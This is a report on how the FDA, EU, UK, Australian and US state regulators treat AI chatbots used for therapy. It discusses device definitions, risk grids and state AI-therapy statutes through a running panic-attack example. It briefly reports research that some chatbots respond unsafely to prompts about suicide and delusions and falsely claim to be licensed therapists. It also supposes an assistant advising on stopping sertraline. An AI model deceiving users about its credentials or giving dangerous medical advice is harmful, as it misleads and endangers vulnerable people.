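Woebot closed its app on 30 June 2025, after about 1.5 million people had used it. Its founder, Alison Darcy, attributed the closure largely to the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation. For most of its life, Woebot had relied on scripts that its staff wrote in advance. Newer language models had overtaken this approach, but Darcy saw no clear regulatory route for using them. A founder's account is bound to be partial, and competition from free general assistants may have contributed. Woebot had spent years running trials and talking to regulators, while people were increasingly having the same conversations with assistants that had not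 gone through either process.

Other firms told the FDA's advisers about similar pressures. The head of Kintsugi, which screens for depression by analysing people's voices, complained of long regulatory cycles and unclear routes to payment. A firm that passes review can still fail to earn its money back. Pear Therapeutics, whose reSET opened the category to other firms, filed for bankruptcy in 2023. Bradley Karlin of ARPA-H, a federal agency that funds health research, said that health insurers currently favour prescription products the FDA has cleared and don't yet cover fully standalone conversational tools. Authorisation therefore has some commercial value, but mostly for products that a clinician prescribes.

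### What the FDA's advisers said in November 2025

The advisory committee met on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI in mental health. Its chair, Ami Bhatt, began by excluding "broadly available" generative AI tools, so the formal discussion covered only products that a company intends for diagnosis or treatment. Members of the public still talked about the excluded tools. William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon and Desmond Ong of the University of Texas presented evidence that general-purpose models respond unsafely to prompts about delusions and suicide, and that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists.

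The FDA asked the committee about a hypothetical therapy chatbot for adults who have major depressive disorder and aren't in therapy, then loosened the conditions step by step.

| Hypothetical product | What the committee advised |
|---|---|
| Adults with diagnosed depression use it at home on prescription | It could widen access. Test it against more than a waiting list, begin with clinician oversight and measure how often it misses signs of danger. |
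| Adults with diagnosed depression buy it over the counter | Consider this only for mild depression, with evidence as strong as for supervised use and a reliable check on the diagnosis. |
| It diagnoses and treats depression over the counter, with no clinician | Current AI cannot reliably do this. Demand close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, extensive randomised trials and a way to stop use when risk is high. |
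| It diagnoses and treats several conditions related to sadness, with no clinician | This carries the highest risk of all and needs a very high standard of evidence. |
| People aged 21 or under use it on prescription | Require large paediatric trials, strict limits on use and continuous clinician oversight. |

The hypothetical product that worried the committee most is also the one most like a general assistant. Anyone can use it without a diagnosis or prescription, and it responds to whatever the person brings up. The difference is that its maker says it is for mental illness. The FDA didn't ask the committee about general assistants, but if the committee is right about the risk, its reasons (the product could miss suicidality or physical causes of symptoms, and nobody would be there to step in) also apply to an assistant that people use in the same way.

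Several speakers doubted that treatment and wellness could be kept separate. Zuckerman said that vulnerable users may move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a wellness app called Ash, disagreed, saying that existing FDA policy already addresses the major risks. He argued that well-designed wellness products carry little risk and opposed overly prescriptive new rules. The panic attack case supports Zuckerman, since the woman went from a breathing exercise to a question about sertraline without changing products.

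### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, with 26 questions for the public. On its page about the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The agency leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the paper's ideas.

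The paper proposes judging the risk of each software function on a grid. One axis measures how independently the function acts, from giving information without suggesting any action, to directing the user to do something, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other measures how much harm could result if someone relied on a wrong answer. According to Innolitics, the FDA puts advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy near the bottom of the grid and advice on adjusting insulin near the top, although both are only text.

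The grid deals with conversation better than the wellness and decision support policies do. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that an answer can become more directive as it gets more specific and personal, even if it avoids words such as "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make it less directive. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA recognises that a chat may become more directive as it goes on. It is also considering whether software for patients is riskier because patients are less able to spot a bad answer.

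In the panic attack case, the breathing exercise would sit low on both axes. Telling the woman to ride the bus for two stops tomorrow directs her to act, but a misjudged step would probably do limited harm. A schedule for coming off sertraline is just as directive and much more dangerous. One conversation can therefore cover much of the grid, and a regulator who looked only at its first few messages would underrate the risk.

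The FDA proposes to test products that can receive any input by borrowing from how medicine assesses doctors, who qualify without facing every case they might meet. A company would first run its finished product through standard benchmarks. Innolitics lists ten elements these could cover, including whether the product recognises an emergency, stays within its stated scope, admits uncertainty and works equally well for different groups. The company would then confirm the results in conditions closer to real care, for example by testing the product on past patients' data, running it unseen alongside clinicians, having actors play patients, asking clinicians to judge its answers or, for some devices, running a prospective trial.

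Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, finds most of these methods reasonable but sees no explanation of how a developer should first decide what counts as a good enough answer when the same question can produce many different ones. The problem is acute in therapy because ten competent therapists would give a frightened patient ten different replies, and a rubric that accepts all of them may also accept a poor one.

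Many companies will build devices on a model that another firm developed, and they may know little about how it works. The FDA therefore suggests voluntary master files, in which a model's developer gives the agency confidential information that device makers can rely on without seeing it. Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc, in Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026), compares this to a gel capsule maker telling the FDA what is in its capsule, so that drug companies can use it without learning the ingredients. A file could describe the model's training data, its known failures in health care and how its developer announces updates. It would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove that the finished product is safe and effective. However, a developer with no medical product of its own gains little by submitting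 a master file.

For general assistants, the most important question is which functions count as devices at all, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper doesn't answer it. The paper says only that "some or all" of the generative AI already used in health care may fall outside the FDA's focus. It also doesn't explain how the grid relates to Classes I, II and III. Answers may take years. The FDA published an earlier discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and its key guidance came well after that.

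### The dispute over the paper

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. One dispute is over the grid's purpose. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce accepts the grid's two axes but wants the FDA to establish that a function is a device before placing it on the grid. The Chamber fears that the grid will become a second classification system, in which small differences in description lead to large differences in cost. It also objects to the word "competency" because it suggests a general ability that no test of specific tasks could show.

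The Chamber also argues that software shouldn't count as riskier just because a patient uses it. For example, it contrasts a tool that gathers information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. The distinction is sensible but doesn't help much with a general assistant, which may do either depending on what the patient types. The Chamber's own test is whether adequate safeguards apply before the output influences a decision, and this would suggest a high risk when a patient acts on the advice alone.

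Commentators also disagree about how much evidence a product needs before it goes on sale. The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty at that stage if the company monitored the product closely afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a trial tests only one frozen version, while monitoring catches failures nobody predicted. Lenz observes that the FDA has offered this trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice. Abrams had told the November meeting that the agency too often approves products first and evaluates problems later.

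Therapy software needs both trials and monitoring. A trial of a few hundred people will probably miss a rare harm, such as a chatbot that encourages one suicidal user in ten thousand, so monitoring is needed to catch it. But monitoring can't easily show that the product works. People given a sham app in Rejoyn's trial improved by about seven points, and a company that only monitored its customers would have seen a similar improvement and credited the app.

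People also disagree about who should do the monitoring. Provider groups argue that companies should be responsible for safety and performance because they are best equipped to evaluate their tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). MedTech Dive reported a similar split over an earlier FDA request about monitoring AI devices. Patients wanted stronger reporting and medical groups wanted manufacturers to do it, while device companies wanted the FDA to rely on its existing rules. People who consult a general assistant on their own have no doctor or hospital to share the monitoring.

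### Why a general assistant fits badly

A device company starts with an indication, which is the condition and the patients its product is for. The indication determines whom to recruit for the trial, what to measure and what the label says. A general assistant has no indication. The woman in the panic attack case also sleeps badly, worries about work and may be depressed, and she discusses all of it in the same chat. Jacobson argues that the rules should change because many patients have several disorders at once, and approvals for a single diagnosis suit them poorly. He may be right about products built for therapy, but a label covering three related disorders would still be much too narrow for an assistant that also writes emails and plans holidays.

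The unlimited range of inputs also makes approval difficult. The FDA's proposed benchmarks would test whether a product stays within its scope when users try to push it further, and Innolitics has advised device makers to build products that users can't turn into ChatGPT. ChatGPT itself could hardly pass such a test, since its appeal is that people can use it for almost anything. A developer that narrowed it to mental health would be building a different product.

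Updates complicate approval because a trial takes months to run, and developers may replace the model behind an assistant before the results are in. The FDA can approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan, in which the company describes what it will alter and within what limits. Such a plan suits a company that adjusts one part of its software. It is much harder to write one for a wholly new model whose behaviour the developer does not yet know. A company that uses another developer's model may not be able to choose when the model changes.

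A developer could avoid some of these problems by building a separate therapy function for panic disorder, keeping its version fixed and testing it against a sham. The developer would then have to pay for the trial, document the software, report adverse events and clear major changes with the FDA. Its general assistant could still assign CBT homework without meeting any of these requirements, as long as the developer did not claim to treat anyone and the FDA did not prove that it had.

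This gives firms a reason to drop their claims rather than test them. Slingshot AI repeatedly tells users of its app, Ash, that the app can't diagnose them and that they should combine it with professional care. These notices may help some users, but they also help keep the product outside device review. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association described the result to the FDA's advisers as a grey area of products that firms market one way and people use as mental health tools. A firm that makes no treatment claims gives up the right to advertise a treatment, a place on doctors' prescription lists and perhaps some payments from insurers. Those might have been worth having for Woebot, but a developer whose assistant already has hundreds of millions of users can do without them.

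## Intended purpose in Europe, the United Kingdom and Australia

A developer that makes no treatment claims is in an even stronger position in the European Union than in the United States. Under 21 CFR 801.4, the FDA can use a product's design and what the firm knows about its users to prove intent. The EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) also depends on the manufacturer's intent, but defines it mainly by the manufacturer's own statements.

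Article 2(1) of the MDR covers software that its manufacturer intends for a specific medical purpose, such as diagnosing, treating or alleviating disease. Article 2(12) defines intended purpose by the information the manufacturer supplies. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Is my product a medical device* (2026), that information consists of the label, the instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements, and the manufacturer's clinical evaluation.

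The manufacturer writes everything on that list. The list excludes message logs that show thousands of people discussing their panic attacks. It also excludes an internal plan to win patients away from therapy apps, although such a plan could help the FDA prove its case.

### Purpose and function in Snitem

France required certification for software that helps doctors prescribe drugs. Snitem, a trade association, and Philips France argued that France could not add its own certificate because some of this software was already a medical device under EU law. Their challenge reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017) is usually known as Snitem. The CJEU still relies on this judgment, although it interpreted the directive that the MDR later replaced.

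The court held that software is a medical device only if its purpose, "defined by the manufacturer", is "specifically medical", and that use in a medical setting is not enough. The court found that a program has a medical purpose if it checks a patient's data against the drugs a doctor is considering and warns of interactions or excessive doses, but not if it only stores records or repeats the contraindications in a drug's instructions. It doesn't matter whether the software acts directly on the body, so producing only text does not exempt a chatbot.

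In the panic attack case, an assistant that repeats the sertraline leaflet's warning about stopping suddenly acts as a reference book. If it uses the woman's dose, her months of treatment and her poor sleep to draw up a schedule for stopping, it acts much more like the French software. But its developer, unlike the French software's makers, has not given it a medical purpose. Snitem and Philips wanted the software to count as a device because that would free it from French certification, so the court did not have to decide what happens when a manufacturer denies a medical purpose but the product does medical work anyway.

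In July 2026, the CJEU ruled in a case where the manufacturer denied that its product had a medical purpose. Diagramm Halbach sold blank identification wristbands to hospitals, with advertising that mentioned medication errors and patient safety. A German association that fights unfair competition argued that this advertising made the wristbands medical devices. According to Sidley's *Is my product a medical device*, the court held that promotional statements count only if they concern how the product is used, and that the product must also objectively perform a medical function. A wristband only identifies the patient, which a nameplate could also do.

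Under the ruling, a product must have a medical purpose and also meet a condition on function to be a device. A general assistant that delivers CBT would probably meet the condition on function, but it would still lack a medical purpose.

### If it acts like a therapist

Ostermann and colleagues (2025) reject this result in *If a therapy bot walks like a duck and talks like a duck then it is a medically regulated duck*. They argue that language models with therapy-like functions should be regulated as medical devices. These models imitate therapeutic behaviour without oversight, and the paper cites documented harms, including suicides. On this view, patients need protection from what a product does to them, regardless of how its maker describes it.

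The argument fits the MDR well when a company offers a character called "Therapist" and invites people to discuss their depression with it. The name and the invitation are the company's own statements about use, and the conversation performs a medical function. Small print saying that the character isn't a real therapist would not change either fact.

For a general assistant, the argument conflicts with the text of the MDR. Article 2(1) requires the manufacturer to intend the medical purpose, and recital 19 adds that general-purpose software is not a device even when people use it in a healthcare setting. Ostermann and colleagues could reply that, in Diagramm Halbach, the court refused to treat a manufacturer's medical-sounding advertising for a wristband as conclusive, so a manufacturer's denial may not be conclusive for a chatbot that acts as a therapist. The reply is fair, but both law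 firms read the ruling as a two-part test, and a court that accepted the reply would have to drop the first part. Article 4 lets the European Commission decide whether a particular product is a device, but the Commission would have to apply the same definition.

The argument is much stronger as a proposal for new law. Legislators would have to decide how much therapy an assistant must provide before the law treats it as a therapist, since almost any chatbot that can hold a conversation will comfort someone who is upset.

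### What Rule 11 would require

If an assistant qualified as a device, Rule 11 in Annex VIII of the MDR would probably determine its risk class. Software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions is in Class IIa, unless those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, which puts it in Class IIb, or death or irreversible deterioration, which puts it in Class III. Most other software is in Class I. Manufacturers can generally certify Class I software themselves, but for higher classes they need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices.

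A chatbot that set graded bus rides to treat panic disorder would probably be in Class IIa. Advice on stopping sertraline could put it in a higher class, because a relapse of severe depression can end in suicide. But classification also depends on the intended purpose, so a manufacturer could aim for the lower class by excluding advice on medicines from that purpose. It would then have to make sure the chatbot refused to give such advice.

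### What the AI Act adds

The EU AI Act covers AI systems whether or not they are medical devices. Since August 2025, it has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, inform the firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents.

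Systemic risks can include large-scale, reasonably foreseeable harm to public health. Dangerous advice about antidepressants, repeated to millions of people, might qualify. But the risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker chatbots can give bad advice too. The code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed names four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Poor therapy is not one of the four, but a developer could identify it as a further risk.

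The Act addresses unintended use more directly through the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use outside the intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour". A woman who asks her email assistant for help with panic attacks fits this definition. However, only providers of high-risk AI systems must assess and reduce the risks from such misuse. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include talking therapy, and an AI medical device is high-risk only if it needs an outside assessment, which under the MDR usually means Class IIa or above. A general assistant's intended purpose keeps it from being a medical device, so the rule on foreseeable misuse doesn't apply to it.

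Amendments in 2026 postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission has drafted guidelines on which systems are high-risk. Their main subjects include exclusions from intended purpose, according to MHC's *Digital Health Mid-year Review 2026* (2026). These exclusions matter to developers whose terms rule out medical use.

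Some parts of the Act apply whether or not a system has a medical purpose. Providers must ensure people know they are talking to an AI, and the Act bans systems that cause significant harm by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age or disability. An assistant can satisfy both rules and still give the woman a dangerous answer about sertraline. If that answer harms her, she may be able to seek compensation separately under the EU Product Liability Directive.

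### Britain looks for implied purposes

Great Britain still uses the older European definition, which is based on the labelling, instructions and promotional materials, while Northern Ireland follows the MDR. The basic position of the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), set out in *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023), is that general-purpose models whose developers make no medical claims are "unlikely to qualify as medical devices", while models that developers adapt or direct towards medical purposes probably do qualify.

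The MHRA has since explained, in *Digital Mental Health Technology* (guidance updated in July 2026), how it assesses a product beyond the firm's claims. It considers whether the product has a medical purpose and whether its functions are complex enough for it to be a device. Software that shows fixed content, like the chapters of a digital book, is too simple to qualify. An AI coach, companion or therapist is complex enough because it gives each user a personalised answer. A general assistant that teaches CBT would easily meet the complexity requirement.

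A medical purpose can be implied. An app for "low mood" may have one if the firm's materials suggest it is also for people with diagnosable depression. The same is true if an app uses a standard depression questionnaire and lets people continue whatever their score. The MHRA suggests that manufacturers check their stated purpose against how typical users understand and use the product.

In another of the agency's examples, a firm's website says its app is for wellbeing, but its social media posts suggest that the app reduces the risk of depression, "and/or" doctors regularly recommend it to people with moderate depression. The firm must either comply with the rules for medical devices or remove the medical suggestions and make sure that nobody uses the app for a medical purpose. The "and/or" means that doctors' recommendations could be enough to require this, even if the firm makes no medical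 claim. If family doctors began to recommend ChatGPT for panic attacks, OpenAI might have to respond. But the guidance is for products "that support mental health and wellbeing", and it is unclear whether the MHRA would apply it to a general-purpose assistant.

The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) concerns software that records and summarises medical consultations, but its reasoning applies more widely because many of these products run on general-purpose models. A disclaimer such as "this product is not for diagnosis" fails if the firm makes or implies medical claims elsewhere. Misuse and unintended outputs do not by themselves create a new intended purpose, but the agency expects manufacturers to design products that stay within the stated one and to address reasonably foreseeable misuse through design before relying on warnings. This guidance is not binding law,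 and a developer outside device law has no clear duty to follow it.

Delegates at an MHRA workshop in February 2026 wanted to go further and let a product's actual functions and risks ultimately decide whether it is a device. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* describes their conclusions but does not adopt them as policy. The delegates thought a chatbot would probably be a device if it said "You have this disease", but not if it said "You may have this disease". That would be a poor dividing line for mental health, because a developer could train its model to write "may" every time, and a frightened person would probably take both sentences to mean much the same thing.

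The delegates also worried that if guardrails make a regulated chatbot refuse questions outside its approved purpose, people may ask a general assistant that will answer them. They therefore recommended that unregulated models stop giving medical advice. The problem is real, but the delegates included industry representatives, and firms with regulated products would gain if free assistants had to refuse. A broad ban could also stop people from getting harmless help, such as a breathing exercise.

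British law may require less than the MDR once a chatbot qualifies as a medical device. Under the old classification rules, software that treats people without diagnosing them seems to belong in Class I, so its manufacturer could certify it without outside review. This advantage is smaller in practice because many app stores have a single UK category, and an app sold in that category must also meet the MDR rules for Northern Ireland.

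Developers of separate health products already face closer attention. *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK* (Pye, 2026) reported in January that OpenAI was keeping ChatGPT Health out of the UK and EU until it had worked through further compliance measures. The MHRA's latest statement, *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026), announced a test programme for AI mental health products on 23 November. On ordinary chatbots, it said only that some may have medical purposes while others may not.

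The UK government has also accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in healthcare. *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026) reports that draft guidance on managing changes to AI medical devices is due by December 2026, with a full plan by spring 2027. The guidance will help firms whose products already count as medical devices.

### Australia makes known use the developer's problem

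Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) also starts from the manufacturer's intended purpose, which it calls "critical" in *Software and AI compliance and reforms*, a set of slides from July 2026. The slides list wellbeing software among the things the TGA doesn't regulate. Clayton Utz's *Healthcare software* notes that the TGA may still regulate a product described as "general information" if documents show a clinical purpose.

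The TGA differs from the other regulators in what it expects of a firm that learns people are using its model for medical purposes. Its *Artificial intelligence (AI)* gives an example very close to the panic attack case. A developer releases a language model to provide general information, then discovers that people use it for health advice, including diagnoses and treatment strategies. The developer must either add controls that prevent the model from giving health advice, or stop supplying it and seek approval for what the TGA calls an off-label use.

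OpenAI and Anthropic already know that people use their assistants this way. Read literally, the page would require them to block health advice in Australia or withdraw the assistants until the TGA approved them.

The legal basis for this is less clear. The TGA says that the use in its example "likely meets the definition of a medical device", but it also says that the definition depends on what the manufacturer intends. The TGA may be assuming that a firm that keeps supplying a product after learning of a medical use has accepted that use as one of the product's purposes. US law allows, but doesn't require, a similar inference for products the FDA has never reviewed. The TGA also doesn't say how much medical use triggers the duty. On the broadest reading, a single user's request for a treatment plan would be enough.

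The TGA has taken actual use seriously in other cases. In *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it challenged developers who say that their AI scribes only summarise consultations. Users had reported that the scribes often also suggest diagnoses or treatments. Medical Republic's *AI scribes come under TGA scrutiny* adds that the agency was watching digital mental health tools. But a scribe has one main purpose and is used by a clinician, which makes it much easier to regulate than an assistant that millions of people use for many purposes.

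### The four approaches compared

The table assumes a general assistant whose developer makes no medical claims but knows that people use it for their mental health.

| Jurisdiction | Does a disclaimer suffice? | Does known actual use count? | Who must act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No. It is one piece of evidence about intent. | Yes, as evidence, but it would probably not be enough alone. | The FDA must prove that the firm intends a medical use. |
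| European Union | Usually, if the firm's other materials are consistent with it. | Not by itself. Foreseeable misuse matters once the product is a device or high-risk AI. | The developer decides first. An authority, or in Germany a competition association, can challenge it. |
| Great Britain | Only if the firm makes or implies no medical claims elsewhere. | It is a check on the stated purpose. Regular recommendations by doctors may imply a medical one. | The developer decides first, and the MHRA can challenge it. |
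| Australia | No, once the developer knows about medical use. | Yes, according to TGA guidance. | The developer must block the use, or stop supply and seek approval. |

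## State laws that restrict AI therapy

American states already regulate who may work as a therapist, so they can restrict AI therapy without deciding whether a chatbot is a medical device. At least eight states (Illinois, Nevada, Utah, Tennessee, Rhode Island, Vermont, Colorado and Maine) now have statutes on AI in mental health care.

These laws apply to very different conduct, though news reports tend to call them bans. For example, *Does Nevada ban AI therapists?* (Adams, 2025) answers "Yes". A company can break Tennessee's law only through what it tells the public about its product, while Illinois's might apply to a company that has never mentioned therapy. Developers of general assistants make no claims about therapy, so this difference matters more to them than the size of the fine.

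### Offering therapy without a therapist

Under Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since 1 August 2025, nobody may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public in the state, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act defines therapy as services "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health. "Improve" is so broad that, without exemptions, the definition could cover a yoga class. The act exempts religious counselling, peer support from people who have been through similar problems, and publicly available self-help materials and educational resources that "do not purport to offer" therapy.

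Separate rules limit how therapists use AI. Therapists may use it for tasks such as billing and keeping notes, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions or hold "therapeutic communication" with clients. The term includes offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress, but only "in a clinical or professional setting". This definition does not make every comforting chatbot illegal, because it applies only to the rules for therapists. The ban on companies depends on the shorter definition of therapy.

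The Vermont General Assembly's *No. 156* (2026) bars corporations and other entities from offering mental health services to the public unless a mental health professional provides the services or they are part of an approved research study. It took effect when the governor signed it on 17 June 2026. Early versions of the bill, which appear in *H.816* (2026), would have barred services that "represent artificial intelligence as providing" diagnosis or treatment. Legislators then changed the bill to restrict offering the services rather than making claims about them, and they dropped an exemption for self-help resources.

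Those changes make Vermont's law look stricter than Illinois's, but its definition of mental health services is narrower. The services must work through therapeutic communications "and therapeutic decisions", and a therapeutic decision is a "final clinical determination" about a diagnosis or about choosing, changing or ending treatment. A chatbot that only comforts people makes no such determination. (Vermont has a second statute, Act 101, which Ungovr's *Vermont* describes as requiring disclosure when chatbots stand in for mental health professionals.)

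Vermont and Illinois also differ on products that the FDA has authorised. In Vermont, a professional may prescribe or recommend an FDA-authorised digital therapeutic if the professional reviews and approves the services. Illinois's act has no exemption for authorised devices, so its text could forbid a company to offer a standalone AI therapist there even after the FDA has granted the company's De Novo request.

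Like these two laws, Rhode Island's targets therapy that a company offers through AI without a licensed professional.

### When the user starts the conversation

The woman in the panic attack case asked her assistant for the breathing exercise, the CBT course and the advice on sertraline. The assistant's developer could argue that it never offered her therapy, because it presented the product as a tool for writing emails. It would probably be right if "offer" has its ordinary meaning of putting a service forward.

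A developer would find it harder to argue that it does not "provide" therapy because users start the exchange. Patients usually contact human therapists first too, and those therapists still provide therapy. The purpose of the service matters more. Illinois covers services "provided to" treat or improve mental health, and Vermont covers communication "intended to diagnose or treat". Both phrases raise the same dispute over intent as device law, but neither statute has an equivalent of the FDA's regulation on how to prove intent. The statutes also leave open whether a developer's message logs count as evidence of its purpose.

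The breathing exercise is the easiest of the three requests to defend under the Illinois act. Self-help books contain the same exercise, so it should fall within the exemption, as long as an answer written for one person still counts as "materials". The CBT course fits the exemption badly because it involves setting a patient a bus ride, finding out how it went and changing the next step, which a book can't do. A person who did that for the public in Illinois would need a licence. The developer could reasonably argue that it provides general conversation and that the woman turned it into therapy, but that argument might not succeed. The sertraline question is closer to medicine than to psychotherapy, so a state might find its law against practising medicine without a licence more useful than the AI statute.

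Vermont's definition might, oddly, make the assistant's most dangerous answer, its advice on stopping sertraline, easier for the developer to defend than the bus rides in the CBT course. The advice concerns ending treatment, but the woman makes the final decision herself, and a patient's own decision is hardly a "clinical determination". In the CBT course, the assistant selects the treatment and changes it each week with nobody reviewing its choices, which looks more like a final determination.

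A state could support a broad reading of the Illinois act by quoting its purpose clause, which names "unregulated artificial intelligence systems" among the unqualified providers that the act is meant to protect people from. But if every helpful reply to a distressed person counted as therapy, developers would have to leave the state or make their assistants refuse such conversations. A court would therefore probably look for a narrower reading. The most plausible one would cover products that a company builds or sells as therapists, and perhaps a general assistant that regularly delivers whole courses of treatment.

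### Claims, and systems built to give care

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) combines a rule about claims with a rule about design. The first bars an AI provider from stating or implying that its system can provide professional mental health care, that people can obtain such care by talking to it, or that it is a therapist, counsellor or doctor. The provider also may not "knowingly cause or program" the system to make those claims. If the assistant tells the woman, unprompted, that it can treat her panic disorder, the company breaks this rule only if it knowingly caused the statement. That would be easier to prove if the company had seen the same promise in thousands of earlier conversations and left the model unchanged.

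The second rule bars any AI system that is "specifically programmed" to provide what would count as professional mental health care if a human provided it. Professional care means services for diagnosing, treating or preventing mental illness that a provider would typically give within their authorised scope of practice. The CBT course could meet that definition. The word "specifically" exempts the general assistant, because its developer built one model for general use, including emails and recipes.

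Summaries of the law tend to omit that word. Adams wrote that the law bars a system that would simulate a professional. NASW Nevada's *AI regulation in Nevada*, written for social workers, quotes the clause in full but puts it under the heading "AI Cannot Provide Therapy or Mental Health Care". That heading is true of a therapy app but probably wrong about ChatGPT, unless the developer has, for example, trained the model on therapy dialogues or instructed it to act as a CBT therapist.

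Safety work could count against a developer, as it could under the guardrail theory in device law. If a company trained its assistant to respond to a panic attack as a good clinician would, a prosecutor could present that training as specific programming.

The Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* objects that the law could deny residents a new form of safe and effective treatment. It is too early to call the treatment effective, because Therabot's trial compared it only with a waiting list. The criticism is stronger when applied to which products the law removes, since it can bar a product designed and tested for therapy while leaving untested general assistants on sale. A company that writes CBT dialogues with experts and tests them in a trial has plainly programmed its system for care, and Nevada's act has no exemption for products with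 FDA authorisation. The act's self-help exemption covers advertisements and other statements about self-help products, so it might not protect the product itself.

Tennessee's statute is less than a page long and restricts only claims about AI systems. Governor Bill Lee signed it on 1 April 2026, and it took effect on 1 July (Healthcare Law Insights, 2026). A person who develops or deploys an AI system may not advertise or represent to the public that it is, or can act as, a qualified mental health professional. This applies whatever the system does, so the law needs no definition of therapy. People can sue under the statute without waiting for the state, which could have significant consequences according to LexBlog (2026). The bill sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation (BillTrack50, 2026). The developer in the panic attack case has made no such claim. If its model produced one in a single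 private chat, a plaintiff would have to argue that this was a representation by the developer "to the public".

Press counts are more likely to misclassify Colorado's act than any other state's. The enacted text, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026), has no ban on offering psychotherapy to the public unless a regulated professional provides it. The bill as first introduced had such a ban, much like Illinois's, according to the summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1195* (2026). Colorado House Democrats announced that the law makes sure that psychotherapy is "human-delivered by a licensed professional", which the introduced bill would have come close to doing.

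The remaining provisions limit how therapists use AI and what companies may claim about it. Therapists may not let an AI system communicate therapeutically with a client unless the therapist takes part in real time. Companies may not use wording that implies that a licensed person provides or endorses an AI system's output, that the output is equivalent to such a person's services, or that the system provides psychotherapy. They also may not suggest that users' data has protection comparable to a therapist's duty of confidentiality. These provisions use the definition of psychotherapy in Colorado's existing licensing law.

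The rule on claims applies to a system's "advertising, interface, or outputs". Including outputs makes it broader than Nevada's or Tennessee's law. If the assistant tells the woman that it is as good as a therapist, or that what she types is as private as a therapy session, that statement is in an output, and the act doesn't expressly require that the company knew of it. A lawyer could still argue that a company doesn't "use" a phrase that its model generated without a script. But the act settles much of what FDA law leaves unclear about a chatbot's unscripted promises.

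Colorado exempts many tools, including coaching, breathing exercises and "therapeutic homework", if they do not diagnose or treat mental disorders and clearly disclose that they are no substitute for clinical care. The breathing exercise could therefore be exempt, and so might the bus rides until someone shows that they treat panic disorder. A second exemption covers technology that the FDA has authorised to deliver behavioural health interventions, but only if it "does not diagnose or treat" mental health disorders. Few authorised products could meet that condition, because companies normally seek authorisation so that they can claim their product treats a disorder. Products under the FDA's enforcement discretion are more likely to meet it.

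### Utah's conditional permission

Utah lets companies offer mental health chatbots but regulates how they do it. The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) took effect on 7 May 2025. It covers generative AI that holds conversations similar to a patient's confidential communications with a therapist, if the supplier represents, "or a reasonable person would believe", that the AI can provide therapy or help a user manage or treat a mental health condition. The law excludes software that only plays scripted material, such as guided meditations, or that only connects people with a human therapist.

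Utah's statute is the only one of these whose definition expressly depends on what a reasonable person would believe about the product. A developer therefore doesn't avoid the definition by staying silent about mental health, and might not avoid it with a disclaimer. Many Americans already use assistants for mental health support, so the belief that one can help someone manage anxiety is not unusual. Utah's legislators presumably had dedicated products in mind, and a court might hesitate to call an assistant a mental health chatbot just because it sometimes behaves like one. On the text alone, though, the woman has a better argument in Utah than in Nevada or Tennessee.

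Utah's law imposes modest duties, none of which concerns the quality of the chatbot's advice. The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before a user first gains access, again after a week without use, and whenever the user asks. Its supplier may not sell or share users' health information or anything they type, with limited exceptions such as sharing with a contractor that needs the information to run the service. The supplier also may not use what people type to choose which products to advertise to them. If the law covered a general assistant, this last rule could apply to requests for recipes as well as descriptions of panic attacks, because the statute defines user input as any content that the user provides to the chatbot.

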